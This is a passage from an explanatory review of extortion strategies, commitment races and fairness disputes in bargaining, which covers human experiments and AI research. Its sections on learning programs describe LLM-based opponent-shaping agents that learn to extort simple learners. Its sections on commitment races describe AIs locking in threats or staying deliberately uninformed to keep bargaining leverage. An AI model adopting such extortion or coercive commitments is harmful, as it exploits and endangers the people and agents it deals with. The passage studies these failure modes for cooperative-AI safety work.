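Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, placed players on networks where each dealt only with its neighbours. If players copied more successful neighbours, extortion usually died out. If they instead switched to whichever strategy did best against their current neighbours, extortioners survived and helped cooperators survive, even where cooperators would otherwise have died out.

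### People facing an extortioner

People who care only about their earnings should learn to cooperate with an extortioner. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 students in Germany. Each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what kind of opponent it was or how long the game would last. Half faced an extortioner with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The others faced a generous program, which also rewards cooperation but never finishes ahead of its opponent. Against every program, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

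The students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs but in only 34% with the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program. The extortioners still finished ahead of their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. The harsher extortioner averaged 1.92 points per round, about half the 3.73 it would have earned from full cooperation.

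Students who resisted the harsher extortioner by cooperating 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. That ratio is close to those in experiments where people can pay to punish others directly.

But some of this may not have been deliberate punishment. The students were almost four times as likely to cooperate after the program had cooperated as after it had defected. Extortioners defect more than generous programs do, so people who simply copied the program's moves would also have cooperated less with extortioners. However, more than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

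Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students hadn't had enough time to learn, or had reacted to what they thought was a greedy person. They ran a similar experiment with 256 students, but varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing against a computer. The extortioner's factor was 3.

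| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students not told about the computer** | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| **Students told about the computer** | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

Extortion did better than generosity only when the students knew about the computer and also played 500 rounds. These students cooperated with the extortioner in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. The extortioner averaged 2.94 per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program.

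Extra time alone didn't help the extortioner, so slow learning can't fully explain why people resisted in the earlier experiment. Knowing that the opponent was a computer also mattered, but it isn't clear why. People may mind unfairness less when it comes from a machine. They may also assume that a machine will keep doing the same thing whatever they do, in which case giving in makes sense. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human with a fixed strategy the same way.

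When people play against other people, some try to extort. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that these players succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

Power also helps extortioners. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could have a partner replaced. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while players who had the same power but didn't extort averaged 22.1 cents. People also seem to value an extortioner who is on their side. In the experiment in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups had to reach a shared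 target, and voters favoured representatives who contributed less than the other groups' representatives and got those representatives to make up the difference.

### Making greed backfire

Press and Dyson studied a fixed extortioner facing an opponent that adapts. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) study the reverse case, in which the extortioner adapts and its opponent's strategy stays fixed. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner who raises its extortion factor earns less against that strategy.

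The generous strategies from the experiments are unbending. With a factor of 2, a generous player ensures that it always falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent does. This seems like a weak defence, but it means that the opponent can't get more than 3. Chen and Fu's formula gives these averages, shown beside what the extortioner would get from someone who always cooperates:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner against a constant cooperator | Extortioner against the unbending player | Unbending player |
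|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 2.14 | 1.29 |

Against an unbending player, an extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will keep lowering it towards 1, where it behaves like tit-for-tat and both players get 3. Until then, the unbending player earns less than it would by giving in. Against a factor of 3, for example, it gets 1.40 instead of 1.91.

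Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where the players' combined payoff is lower when one exploits the other than when both defect. The usual payoffs don't meet this condition, because exploitation yields a total of 5 (5 + 0) and mutual defection only 2 (1 + 1). In games that do meet it, win-stay, lose-shift scores more than any extortioner, though both players do worse than they would by always defecting.

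Holding firm is pointless if the extortioner never adapts. It can also fail if the extortioner cares more about winning than about earning, since most unbending players still earn less than the extortioner. In an example from Chen and Fu, an extortioner with a factor of 2 gets 2 while its unbending opponent gets 1.5. In a population of just these two types, selection favours the extortioner. Becks and Milinski found something similar among people in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Their extortioners could earn a bonus for being competitive, and some opponents gave up trying to discipline them.

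An unbending player also has to notice the extortion, which is difficult because extortion looks much like ordinary reciprocity with a slight bias. Some unbending strategies are risky against opponents that can learn a wider range of strategies, because such an opponent may learn either to cooperate or always to defect, depending on where it starts.

Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at the same time. Unbending players could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. A follow-up, *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), studied players who deal only with their neighbours. It found that unbending strategies limited extortion however high the extortion factor was.

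### Programs that learn to extort

Learning programs can discover extortion without being taught it. A simple learning program changes its behaviour to earn more but ignores how its moves affect what its opponent learns, so Press and Dyson's extortioner can exploit it. Researchers have also built programs that account for this effect, a technique called opponent shaping. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), two of these programs, LOLA and M-FOS, spontaneously rediscovered strategies from game theory. LOLA, from 2018, uses an explicit model of its opponent, while M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), does not.

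Such programs tend to end up extorting simple learners. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that all the shaping methods it compared did so in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) examined this behaviour more closely and found it similar to Press and Dyson's strategies. The match isn't exact, partly because a shaping program tries to maximise its earnings over the whole time its opponent is learning, not just after the opponent has finished.

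That difference can leave the opponent much worse off. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents built on large language models. When two simple learners played each other, they ended up defecting, and each received an average payoff of 1. When a shaping agent played a simple learner, the shaping agent averaged 3.96 and its opponent only 0.1. No fixed extortion strategy could have earned the shaping agent that much, and the opponent would have done far better by always defecting. During training, the shaping agent cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally cut back further.

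A fair-minded learner can lead a selfish one towards cooperation instead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests that an agent could in principle overcome extortion by punishing it, if the agent knew that its opponent could change. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* simulates a gentler method, in which the fair-minded learner tries to bring the two scores closer when they are far apart and to raise their total when they are nearly equal. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, while most pairs with at least one fair-minded learner ended up cooperating.

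Extortion can produce cooperation by itself if both extortioners keep adapting. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers trained agents against a varied pool of opponents. The agents learned to infer their opponent's strategy during a game and play the most profitable response. This made them easy to extort, and other agents learned to extort them. But when the researchers trained two of these extortioners against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners, which never adapt, would have kept getting a payoff of 1 each.

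## Do agents that punish threats stop races to commit first?

Agents that punish threats can stop these races if the agents who might race expect to meet them. A proposer that expects most responders to refuse a demand for 8 gains nothing by committing to it, no matter how early. But an agent that commits early has to guess whom it will face. If it wrongly expects a responder that will concede, it will already have committed to the demand by the time the responder refuses. People who have argued about this mostly disagree about how often capable agents would guess wrong.

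### Bullies and cowards

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a race between consequentialists, in the narrow sense of agents that choose entirely by the expected results of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent doesn't care whether somebody deliberately made its options bad.

He calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to the incentives others create, so they give in to credible threats. The same agent can be a bully when it proposes, by locking in a demand for 8, and a coward when it responds to that demand, by taking the remaining 2.

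Reputation usually keeps this in check. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite much more bullying. Reputation matters less when a single encounter is important enough or when few others will hear about it. Repeated encounters don't reliably help, because they can also sustain very unfair divisions.

Among such agents, the first to commit to 8 gets 8 and the other gets 2. But an agent that commits early knows less about whom it will face. Suppose it thinks that 20% of the agents it might meet would refuse a demand for 8. If it commits now, it expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If it first finds out whom it is facing, it can ask refusers for 5 and conceders for 8, for an average of 7.4. However, the other agent might commit to 8 in the meantime, leaving the agent that waited with 2. If the chance of that is above 18.5%, the agent does better to commit without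 finding out whom it is facing.

Both agents can reason this way, and if both commit to 8, both get nothing. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Their combined payoff is highest if they keep passing, but each wants to end the game just before the other does.

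Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents would weigh the danger of disaster, but the fear of being second would still push them to commit sooner than is good for them as a group. When they commit, they might not yet be as wise as we are. He also doubts that we can infer much about AI from the rarity of brutal threats among people. A person can't make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas a program might do so by changing its own code, and others might be able to check the change. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless only because she couldn't bind herself to do it.

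Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

### What it means to be first

A commitment gives an agent an advantage in this race only if the other agent learns of it or predicts it before choosing. Suppose one agent commits on Monday and another on Tuesday, but neither hears about the other's commitment until Wednesday. The first agent gains nothing from its head start, because the second chose without knowing about the first's commitment. An agent can also win by committing later, if the other predicts the commitment and adapts to it in advance. In Kokotajlo's description, each agent learns about others and makes choices on its own timeline. At any point, a consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far.

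This makes thinking about the other side risky. An agent that predicts what its opponent will do, perhaps by running a model of it, learns of the opponent's commitment and may then give in to it. The agent therefore has a reason to settle its own policy before thinking hard about anyone else's. Switching to updateless decision theory, which plans for every situation, is like making a great many commitments at once, and no real agent can think through all of them beforehand. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself.

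Even two careful agents can make incompatible demands if they learn of each other's commitments too late. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either can see the other's. With 10 units, their demands total 12 and they get nothing. If either had seen the other's commitment in time, it could have accepted the remaining 4.

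One remedy is for each AI to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has locked in an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni explains that an AI might reject this because, if others know it will back down, they have a reason to demand more. Each AI may therefore decide that an unconditional commitment is safer.

### Bargainers who bind themselves

*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two bargainers who decide at the same time whether to commit to a demand at a small cost. It rules out, step by step, every strategy that does worse than another whatever the opponent does. If attempts to commit always succeed, three outcomes remain. One side takes everything in two of them, and the third has a high chance of conflict. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to claim everything and end in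 conflict with probability q².

With 10 units and q = 0.8, both attempts succeed 64% of the time, and the players fight. In 32% of cases only one player's attempt succeeds, and that player takes all 10. In the other 4% both attempts fail and they split evenly. Each player averages 1.8, ignoring the small cost, when they could have had 5 each. But a player that stayed flexible while the other kept trying would average only 1, so neither has a reason to stop.

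Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study bargainers who can keep talking. Each side might be a stubborn type that never changes its demand, and ordinary bargainers imitate this type, hoping the other side will concede first. Ordinary responders also imitate stubborn ones in Kreps and Wilson's model of a long series of encounters, but in Abreu and Gul's model both sides do so at once.

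Suppose two bargainers each demand 8 of 10 units and seem equally likely to be stubborn. An ordinary bargainer could get 2 by conceding immediately, and in equilibrium its opponent concedes just often enough that waiting is also worth 2. Two ordinary bargainers therefore expect only 4 units of value together, and the other 6 are lost to delay. If stubborn types make many different demands but are extremely rare, the delay disappears and equally patient bargainers split the total evenly.

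### Making an early commitment unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. A proposer that faces graded refusal can't improve its average payoff by committing earlier, because the responder's answer depends on the size of the demand and not on when the proposer committed. The responder also doesn't try to hurt the proposer beyond making greedy demands unprofitable.

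He is also suspicious of any theory in which one of two very intelligent agents gets 9 units because it moved "logically first" and the other can only take 1, especially if the winner is the less capable thinker. He says he felt the same way about the claim that two perfectly rational agents who know all about each other must both defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. That led him to look for a different decision theory, and he likewise recommends looking for a way out of commitment races.

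Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, but pointed out that an agent following Yudkowsky's rule isn't a consequentialist in his narrow sense, because it sometimes turns down 4 units when 4 is the most it can get. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle such cases well, but worries that people may build AI systems that don't. Most standard accounts of rationality recommend the best response to whatever the other side does, which works well when an agent acts alone. By the time an AI can change how it makes decisions, it may already be racing to commit first.

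Kokotajlo later argued that the pressure to race depends on whom an agent expects to meet. A bully gains most among consequentialists. If many agents have defences against exploitation, bullying wastes resources, starts fights and may lead the others to gang up on the bully. An agent that understands this also has a reason to stop being a consequentialist. He also thinks few agents will start out as consequentialists unless someone designs them that way. People have inherited habits and customs for dealing with bullies, and AI systems may pick up some of them.

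Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident. He has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer from one simple game to a general theory. He suggests that everyone may just try to win the race as cleverly as possible, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have, and that he couldn't derive a solution from first principles either.

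The two sides also read human history differently. Wei Dai notes that people give in to bluffs and that governments often negotiate with terrorists, so an AI that learned from humans might be no better at resisting threats. Kokotajlo answers that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most places because governments suppress it. This example supports the hope that societies can control bullying, but through police and prisons more than through victims refusing to give in.

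### When the committer guesses wrong

DiGiovanni objects that a defence against exploitation deters only those who take it into account. A greedy agent may commit before it knows whom it will meet, relying on prior beliefs about its opponent that may be wrong.

Suppose a proposer believes that 20% of responders would refuse a demand for 8. It expects an average of 6.4 from the demand, more than the 5 it could get by being fair, so it commits. In fact 90% refuse, and it averages only 0.8. If it had known the true refusal rate, it would have asked for 5, because demanding 8 yields less than 5 on average when more than 3/8 of responders refuse.

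The damage depends on how the 90% refuse. The table assumes that the other 10% concede.

| What the 90% do | Proposer's average | Responders' average | Destroyed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| Graded refusal, exponent 2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Graded refusal, exponent 1.01 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The most lenient rule limits the damage best, but it leaves the proposer with more than a fair split would, so even a perfectly informed proposer would make the greedy demand. A firmer rule would deter a proposer that knew about it, but both sides lose more when the proposer guesses wrong.

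A proposer with a permanent commitment can't lower its demand, even if it learns from repeated refusals that it should. DiGiovanni adds that an agent may avoid updating its beliefs for fear of losing bargaining power. If others know that it lowers its demands whenever it learns that they will refuse, they have a reason to become refusers, so it may prefer to stay ignorant and keep demanding 8.

Kokotajlo replied that a greedy agent of this sort doesn't exploit a refuser, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. A rock can't be exploited, and neither can someone who never gives in to threats, although both can be damaged. DiGiovanni agreed, but thought this was close to true by definition. He doubted that refusing reliably spares an agent the harm. He also rejected the suggestion that anyone who carries out a pointless threat must be stupid, since the commitment may have looked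 profitable when the agent made it.

DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo disagree less about how common such agents would be. DiGiovanni thinks these commitments would probably be rare, because only an agent with unusually extreme values and little to lose would make them. He is unsure whether that would hold for AI systems with goals very different from ours. Kokotajlo accepts that if enough agents have already committed to harming anyone who won't surrender, resisting them may not be worth it.

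### Refusal is also a commitment

A refuser faces the same timing problem as a bully. It wants the proposer to learn its policy before choosing a demand, and it wants to settle that policy before learning what the proposer will do. Kokotajlo acknowledges that an agent has a reason to commit first whether it is committing to exploit others or to resist exploitation.

The table shows the conflict, with the proposer's payoff first. The proposer either commits to demanding 8 without looking at the responder or looks first and asks for what it can get. The responder either refuses every demand for 8 or makes an exception for proposers who committed without looking.

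| | Responder refuses all demands for 8 | Responder makes the exception |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer commits to 8 without looking** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **Proposer looks first** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the responder refuses everyone and the proposer looks first. In the other, the responder makes the exception and the proposer commits. Each side gets the equilibrium it prefers if the other adapts to its policy. If each expects the other to adapt, the proposer commits, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

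Suppose every proposer would commit blindly to a demand of 8 against responders who make an exception for blind commitments, but a fraction s would look first if they expected responders to refuse. A responder that refuses every such commitment averages 5s, compared with 2 for giving way, so refusal is the better policy if s is above 40%. This threshold falls to 20% if proposers might commit to 9, and rises to 80% if they might commit to 6. Outright refusal is therefore hardest to justify against slightly greedy demands like those in DiGiovanni's example. Graded refusal handles these demands better. At its lenient setting, the responder still averages 3.3 from a proposer committed to 6, which lowers the threshold from 80% to about 40%.

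A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, responding to Samin's version of graded refusal, made the general point that a threatener and their target both have to decide whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. The target has a reason to adopt a fixed policy that makes threats unprofitable, but the threatener has the same reason to adopt one that makes resistance unprofitable. Some factors may favour the target, such as cooperation among many potential targets, but others could favour the threatener.

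Proposers can use graded refusal too. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, a critic imagined an agent that checks what its opponent considers fair and punishes the opponent for having the wrong standard. Suppose a proposer thinks 8 is its fair share and meets a responder that insists on 5. By agreeing just under 40% of the time, the proposer can hold the responder's average just under the 2 it would have got by accepting the proposer's standard. The mathematics is the same as in Yudkowsky's rule, so a responder that adapts will settle for 2, just as a proposer that adapts to Yudkowsky's rule will settle for 5.

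Yudkowsky denies that highly intelligent agents would compete to be one step more sophisticated than each other. If an opponent were foolish enough to try this with him, he would refuse every offer below 9, however sophisticated the opponent became. The critic replied that this hurts the responder as well as the opponent, because the responder loses the 1 unit on offer. And the idea that one shouldn't reward such contests is itself a standard of fairness, which other agents may not share.

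The critic is right that the formula can't choose between 5 and 8. Ellingsen's evolutionary argument for insisting on half could break the tie, but only where both sides can see what half would be. (What happens when they sincerely disagree is a separate problem.)

### Refusing to look

A commitment influences only those who know about it, so an agent can also defend itself by not finding out. In Chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see whether the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so this can't influence them. If the other driver sees the blindfold, they have no reason to throw out the wheel.

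Kokotajlo doubts that this ends the race, because it only moves the race to an earlier stage, when the drivers choose what to observe. Each driver now has to guess whether the other is watching. If both wrongly think the other can still see them, both may throw out their steering wheels and crash.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes such choices in a more general model. Before two AIs bargain, each can restrict its later choices, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. News of a commitment may take a while to arrive. Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, has worked out a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet bind herself to it. Bob, the other, could commit to a high demand in the meantime, but would only want to if he thought it would influence her. Alice might therefore avoid learning about Bob's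 commitments until she can bind herself to her policy. This is risky because Bob might do the same.

The AIs have options besides a rigid demand and surrender. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept, and otherwise holds out for at least half. Any agent that she can read would therefore do well to be firm. But the model doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other, or that they reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks that assuming an equilibrium would hide too much of the problem, so in *Taboo “equilibrium”* he looks for mechanistic explanations of conflict instead. Because only two agents interact at a time, the model leaves out reputation, which may be one of the refusers' main advantages.

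*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about choosing without looking at the other side first. The post argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs, AI systems far more capable than people) would have no need to rush to commit. They might never meet, and might influence each other only by running simulations. An agent that hasn't yet simulated the other side can think about its own commitment for almost as long as it likes, because nothing the other side does can influence it yet. Two such agents would know that neither had simulated the other, and each would probably demand close to half.

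The post adds a rule to limit the damage if the demands overlap slightly. Suppose each agent commits to 5.1 of the 10 units. They start with 5 each, and each destroys whatever the other holds above 4.9. Each then destroys a further half unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of 5.1. These losses increase the shortfall and trigger further, smaller losses, until each has 4.7. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 7 in the hope that the other would give in, and still keep 4.9 if the other held out for 5.1. But the losses stay small only if the agents guess each other's demands well. Two agents that each committed to 6 would end up with 2 each, destroying 6 of the 10 units.

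Its author at first gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add the exception in the table above to its commitment, so that it yields to an opponent that committed before it could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged that opponent to commit. But if agents generally make this exception, committing blindly becomes advantageous after all.

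A commenter on the post, like the defenders of blanket refusal, argued that refusing punishes the earlier decision to make an unfair commitment. The commenter added that if greedy agents often bind themselves and then hide how it happened, responders will learn to suspect everyone who seems unable to bargain.

The author found this plausible but not certain. It requires a responder's way of deciding to influence an earlier agent, which may have been too simple to model the responder in detail. That agent might still have anticipated the general reasoning, as a burglar can expect a house to be locked without knowing who lives there.

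### Samin and DiGiovanni in 2026

The dispute resumed when DiGiovanni published his research agenda on making conflict less damaging for agents that may disagree about what is fair. Samin replied that he expected smart agents to solve the problem without any special bargaining method, and pointed to his own article on graded refusal.

DiGiovanni summarised the article as claiming that the two sides split things fairly if the other side adapts to the policy, and at least avoid destroying everything if it doesn't. Samin had concluded that it is harmless for others to commit first, since it isn't rational to threaten someone with this policy. DiGiovanni replied that this holds only if the threatener knows about the policy. Bob may have committed earlier, when he expected to meet someone with a different policy.

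The harm from Bob's mistake depends on the case. If he has locked in a demand for 6, graded refusal destroys only 1.7 units on average, which is tolerable. But if he is the earlier kidnapper, who would lose almost nothing by harming the hostage, and he has committed because he wrongly believes that families always pay, the policy does little to protect the hostage.

The policy also doesn't help the two AIs that have each locked in 60%. Graded refusal works because the responder can still accept an unfair demand some of the time, and neither AI can do that now. At least one of them would have had to adopt the policy before entering the race.

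So Samin would have to show that agents able to make binding commitments will usually expect resistance, or will wait until they can check. He could argue that an agent intelligent enough to bind itself could also foresee how other intelligent agents would respond. That would be convincing if such agents all reasoned alike, but well-informed people still disagree about the basics of decision theory, and one participant in the earlier discussion took this as evidence that AI systems might not converge either. Samin would also have to show that few agents still concede, because the lenient version of his rule makes greed only slightly unprofitable.

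DiGiovanni would have to show that serious mistakes are likely, not just possible. If an AI could otherwise get an even split of 5 each, locking in a demand for 6 is worthwhile only if the AI thinks the chance of conflict is below one in six. When both commit, each has badly misjudged the other. It is hard to see why very capable agents would risk so much for 1 extra unit when they could investigate first.

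AIs would need less confidence to commit first if they feared being second. An AI that expects the other to lock in 60% unless it does so first would get 6 by committing successfully and 4 by waiting, so it will accept up to a one in three chance of conflict. DiGiovanni's case is strongest if AI systems learn to bind themselves before they learn to verify each other's commitments, since each would then have reason to fear a commitment it couldn't yet see. Samin's case is strongest if they develop both abilities at the same time.

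## What happens when two punishers disagree about what is fair?

Both punishers can end up with nothing, even if each sincerely believes its own demand is fair. With graded refusal, most of these deals go through, but some still fail at random. Another approach is to leave the disagreement unresolved and try to make a failed bargain less harmful.

Many deals have no standard as obvious as an even split, because the two sides place different values on what they are dividing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that people can disagree about fairness even when everyone knows exactly what each deal is worth to everyone else. Its example is a conflict between two well-known standards, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions.

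### Two standards for one deal

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, are planning a joint venture, and both get 0 if they can't agree. One deal is worth 0 to Ana and 8 to Ben, another is worth 6 to each, and a third is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben. They can also draw lots between deals, so their average payoffs can fall anywhere on the line from (0, 8) to (6, 6) or the line from (6, 6) to (10, 0). These two lines form the frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses.

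The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here it is (6, 6), with a product of 36. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of the most it could possibly gain. Ana could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 8, so Ben gets 0.8 times as much as Ana. The point on the frontier with that ratio is about (6.52, 5.22), which gives each of them about 65% of their maximum.

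Ana does better under Kalai-Smorodinsky and Ben does better under Nash, but each can defend their standard on principle. Both standards pick a deal on the frontier and treat the two sides alike. Both also pick the same deal whatever scale we use to measure each side's payoffs. (So Ben can't argue that (6, 6) is fair because the numbers are equal. If we counted Ana's payoffs in tenths of a unit, the same deal would be (60, 6).)

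Ben can object that Ana's claim relies on deals nobody would choose. If every deal worth more than 8 to Ana were removed, each side could gain at most 8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then move to (6, 6), while the Nash solution would stay the same.

Ana can reply with a case that makes Ben's standard look odd. Suppose a new deal becomes available that is worth 10 to her and 5 to Ben. For any amount Ana gets, the most Ben could get is now at least as high as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (10, 5), so Ben gets 1 less than before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.27, 5.82), and both gain.

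### What the clash costs

If Ana refuses anything below 6.52 and Ben refuses anything below 6, no deal satisfies them both, so they get nothing. Yet the deals they consider fair differ by only about half a unit for Ana and three-quarters of a unit for Ben.

Suppose Ana proposes her deal and Ben responds with graded refusal. By his standard she should get 6, so he accepts a deal that gives her 6.52 slightly less often than 6/6.52, or about 92% of the time. Ana averages just under 6 and Ben about 4.8. That is far better than nothing, but the deal fails about 8% of the time, and Ben averages less than Ana offered him. If Ben proposes (6, 6) instead and Ana uses graded refusal, she accepts about 87% of the time and each averages 5.2.

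Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal avoids the lottery if the two can settle for deals below the frontier. Each agent starts with the deal it considers fair and lists others it would accept that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. For example, Ben might accept less than the 6 he considers fair as long as, for every unit he gives up, Ana gets a tenth of a unit less than he considers fair for her. If Ana makes a similar list starting from her own fair deal, the two lists meet at about (5.92, 5.16).

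| How they settle it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the Nash solution | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Both accept the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 6.52 | 5.22 |
| Each insists on their own standard | 0 | 0 |
| Ana proposes, Ben uses graded refusal | 5.99 | 4.80 |
| Ben proposes, Ana uses graded refusal | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| Both use lists, with a penalty of one tenth | 5.92 | 5.16 |

With lists, each gets slightly less than the *other* side's standard would have given them, so neither gains from a self-serving idea of fairness. A smaller penalty wastes less. As it shrinks towards zero, the result approaches (6, 5.22), where each gets exactly what the other thinks they deserve. The method in *Cooperative Oracles* also leads to that point if each agent's fair set contains every deal that gives the other no more than it deserves by that agent's standard. But with no penalty, Ana could adopt a greedier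 standard and only Ben would lose by it.

A coin toss between the two standards would give Ana 6.26 and Ben 5.61 on average, which is better for both than the lists. However, Ana would then get more than Ben thinks is fair, so he would reward her for holding a standard that suits her. Anyone who expected to meet Ben would have a reason to develop a standard like Ana's.

### Learning agents with different standards

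Two companies might separately train AI systems to negotiate for them and discover only when the systems meet that they follow different standards of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues simulated this with small learning programs in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

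An agent that wants the largest total will aim for B, and one that wants to help whoever is worse off will aim for S. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, so the coin toss is best by the Nash standard. All three are reasonable ways to cooperate, but two agents that aim for different ones often get nothing.

The researchers used two learning methods. One was LOLA, the opponent-shaping program described earlier. The other trains an agent to cooperate according to a chosen welfare function and to punish partners that don't cooperate. A welfare function is a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the group. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly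 worse if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones.

Some of the losses came from misplaced punishment. In a coin-collecting game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard of fairness for selfishness and punished it. Any agent disposed to punish threats risks this mistake, because an honest disagreement can look exactly like a greedy demand.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing, an agent checks whether its partner is following a different standard. If so, it picks again from its own set instead. In the game with B and S, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common.

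But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both the largest total and a more equal division will end up with the more equal division whenever its partner accepts nothing else. If Ben accepts either standard and Ana accepts only hers, they will settle on 6.52 for her and 5.22 for him. So each agent has a reason to accept few standards, even though they all lose if everyone does this. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a trade-off remains between cooperating with many kinds of partner and being hard to exploit.

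### Improving the outcome without agreeing on fairness

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Ana and Ben would both like one, but they can't always tell whether a proposed agreement qualifies. If each expects the other to give in, each may consider any compromise a loss.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing how the agents bargain so that all of them end up at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two countries are about to fight over a territory, and one has a 70% chance of winning. They could instead hold a lottery that gives that country a 70% chance of getting the territory. Each country's chance stays the same, and both avoid the damage of a war. They don't have to agree on who deserves the territory, but they need a lottery with the right odds.

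The idea grew out of a narrower one called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Oesterheld later developed the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

### Surrogate goals

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market.

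Suppose that leaving would cost Bob $300 and bring Alice $200, that the advertisements would do $500 of damage to Bob, and that his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. A surrogate goal works as follows:

1. Before any threat arrives, Bob gives his agent a second goal. It must care about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements.
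2. Bob makes sure that Alice knows this.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 unless Bob leaves. The agent gives in 60% of the time, as before.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100, as she would have anyway. Bob loses nothing.

| Alice's threat | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | +$80 | −$380 |
| Burn $100 | +$80 | −$180 |
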